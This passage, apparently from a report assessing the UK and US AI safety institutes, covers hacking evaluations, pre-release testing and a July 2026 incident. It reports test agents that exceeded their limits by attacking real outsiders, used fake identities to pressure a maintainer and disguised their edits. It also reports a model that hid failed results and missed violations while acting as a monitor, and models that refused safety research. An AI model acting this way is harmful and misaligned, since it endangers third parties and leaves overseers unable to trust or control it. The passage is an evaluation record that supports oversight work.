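The finding was also less surprising than it might seem, because the institute's own trends report had already cited outside estimates of four to eight months for the general gap between open and closed models. The new information was the gap in hacking specifically and the price of running the models. At the developers' list prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

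CAISI reached much the same answer about GLM-5.2 in its own assessment. CAISI (2026) judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, four months older, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, six months older. It plots models on a scale where a lead of D points multiplies the odds of solving a task by

10^(D/400)

If a model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has a 91% chance (odds of 10 to 1), and a model 100 points ahead has a 64% chance. A scale like this measures how much better one model is than another, which a gap in months can't. If closed models suddenly improve a lot, an open model can be four months behind and still be far weaker.

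In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought unusually large jumps in hacking ability. That summer, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder. ExploitBench came from Carnegie Mellon University, not the institutes.

CAISI has a political reason to find fault with Chinese models, since the administration asked it to study them, but its results don't look slanted in any simple way. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to obey a hijacker's instructions. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 was more mixed. CAISI found that the model would help develop attacks and refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but that it seemed harder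 to hijack than other Chinese open models. The bigger problem is that CAISI publishes much less about American models, so the public can't compare the two fairly.

### What developers learned, and when

Companies seldom say that an institute found something their own staff had missed. OpenAI came close in September 2025, when it credited CAISI with finding two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer for the customer. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws harmless. CAISI's staff showed that an attacker could get past those protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This is strong evidence of research capacity, and it comes from the company that had the embarrassing flaws.

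The evidence that the institutes deliver results before a product's release is weaker. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its staff understand the product, but they found the flaws after the launch. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, two months before ChatGPT Agent came out. OpenAI said that it received more than a dozen reports from the institute and that some of them led to engineering fixes.

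The institute has also tested models' alignment before release. For *Investigating models for misalignment*, AISI staff tested whether an unreleased version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research while working as a coding assistant inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage in any of four models, but Opus 4.5 and an older model often refused to help with safety-related research. The team built its test on Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic had made freely available, so the institute uses methods from companies as well as supplying them. The methods paper appeared in April 2026, five months after Anthropic had released Opus 4.5.

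According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. This work includes its tests of Mythos 5, whose results Anthropic had before the launch. But there is no clear public case of a company delaying a launch because of an institute's result. The count also doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities were serious or already known.

CAISI finished assessing the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after its release, and published a summary on 17 July. That is soon enough to help a cautious business decide whether to use the model, though many programmers will have downloaded it in its first week.

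### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. It set seven models a puzzle in which an agent must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and ran the puzzle 122 times. Staff had connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see what the models could do at their best. Evaluators commonly did both.

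Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 in nine runs and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project, then created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

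Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same puzzle, and later agents found and used what it had left.

The institute's safeguards failed in several ways. No one was watching the runs live, so the behaviour went on for up to three days before general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff then stopped everything within an hour. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the puzzle without going beyond the test, but agents also misbehaved in correctly configured runs. AISI also admitted it hadn't reconsidered the risk of internet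 access quickly enough as models improved.

The institute had some warning, because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in which its models had gained access to outside organisations' real systems. Two of the best-funded companies made comparable mistakes, so government pay or hiring probably did not cause the institute's. But UK AISI chose to give its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's models got it by accident. A government body also depends more on trust than the companies do, because it asks them for unfiltered models.

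The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months while it tightened internet access and set up live monitoring. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause, which resulted from the institute's own mistake, overlapped with the weeks when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, so even with access the institute wouldn't have run those tests on the new model at launch.

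The incident also led to original research. Staff rebuilt the situation as a simulation, ran Mythos 5 and other models through it many times, and questioned the models about what the test allowed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less.

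Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so they may only have been better at detecting tests. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model identified the scenario as a simulation. This matters to every company that uses simulated tests to decide whether a model is safe.

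The institute published a first account within a week of finding the problem and the investigation less than three months after that, which was impressively quick for a new institute. Few outsiders could have done the research, since it required a realistic cyber range and a model with its filters off. Anthropic published a parallel analysis on the same day and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But Anthropic studied the same transcripts, so the two are not independent discoveries of the problem.

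UK AISI also had a conflict of interest, because it investigated its own failure. In August it said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but the two organisations hadn't settled the scope. UK AISI wants companies to accept outside scrutiny, so it should accept it too and publish the review in full. It is also unclear how much the incident changed what Anthropic did. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published the day before it launched Mythos 5.1, the company was still analysing the incident.

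### The letter to the Prime Minister

The directors' letter to Andy Burnham of 29 November 2026 was mainly about AI systems that help build their successors. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that companies were already using AI to develop their next models and that this was speeding up the work. They were unsure how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually improve itself with no human involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

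Some of the letter's evidence came from the companies, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). The letter cited Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It also cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. An institute without a right to company records has to rely on such figures.

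The letter also drew on the institute's own tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Faisal, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When it was checking transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of the transcripts, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, or written reasoning. If that is right, more information made the model a worse supervisor, perhaps because the reasoning made a violation sound justified. This would matter because companies increasingly use models to monitor other models. In 85% of runs the model suspected it was being tested, which makes it hard to know how it would behave outside tests.

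The letter was very timely. The next day Burnham quoted it to MPs and published it. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

The letter was one of several influences on Burnham's intervention. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated, and a cyberattack that probably used AI had just forced the benefits system offline. In Byrne's transcript, Burnham attributes his intervention to those conversations, other leaders and the institute. He would probably have said something similar without the letter, but it let him base his warning on advice from government scientists rather than companies with products to sell.

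### Work that outlasted its leaders

UK AISI's measurement of hacking ability has the longest continuous record, running since 2023 through several changes of director. Its staff now have 96 short tasks, but they used only 70 to compare open and closed models so that they could also compare the results with older ones. A team that wants its results to be comparable three years later has to plan for continuity in this way, which also helps new staff continue earlier work.

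Alignment testing also continued after Geoffrey Irving left. Four of the five people who wrote the April paper on sabotage also worked on the October investigation of Mythos 5, with two others. That is a good sign, but it's not a strong test of whether the work can survive losing its leader, because one of the four was Xander Davies, who leads the Red Team and hasn't left. The persuasion work hasn't faced that test either, since Summerfield is the one senior scientist from the early hires who seems to have stayed in post. The alignment theory work did lose its leader, Irving, and there is little public sign so far that the institute has rebuilt it since he and his colleagues left for Resolution.

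CAISI's assessments of Chinese models survived more upheaval. It published the DeepSeek assessment seven months after its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left. It published the GLM-5.2 assessment in the month Chris Fall resigned, despite reported limits on its publications in June. But the administration had asked for work on Chinese models, so the assessments may have survived more because of political demand than because the research team was robust. CAISI's work on cheating and hijacking is a better guide to the team's strength, because the technical staff who did it seem to have had more freedom to choose the subject.

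Inspect is the most likely of these projects to last, because Meridian Labs, a separate organisation, now develops it alongside UK AISI, and anyone can copy the code.

### What smaller institutes and outside teams contributed

The international network of institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 the members completed their first guide to best practice in evaluation, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

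The institutes have published three joint testing exercises, all modest in scale. The first was in November 2024, when American, British and Singaporean staff ran similar tests on the same open-weight model to see why their scores differed. The second covered safety in ten languages, and the third covered AI agents.

The smaller institutes mattered most in the second exercise, because a tester who doesn't speak Kiswahili or Korean can't tell whether a chatbot's answer in that language is harmful, and an automated grader may be wrong too. Adan and colleagues describe how Kenya's researchers first annotated answers and later designed tasks for the exercise on agents. But because the leaders of each exercise ran the models, the smaller institutes gained little experience of running a test from start to finish. More joint exercises won't change that unless the larger institutes share computing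 power and let others lead.

The Alignment Project builds capacity by funding researchers outside government. Its grants total over £27 million, or about £450,000 a team on average, which is enough for two or three researchers for a couple of years. Part of the money came from companies, including OpenAI. Most teams have had their grants for less than a year, so it's too early to judge their research.

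The grants are still some evidence of the institute's own ability, because choosing good projects in a young field takes scientific judgement. And if a future minister closed the institute, many of the people it had funded would carry on in their universities. But a government with an urgent question about an unreleased model can't easily call on 60 scattered teams, most of which have no access to such models and no security clearance.
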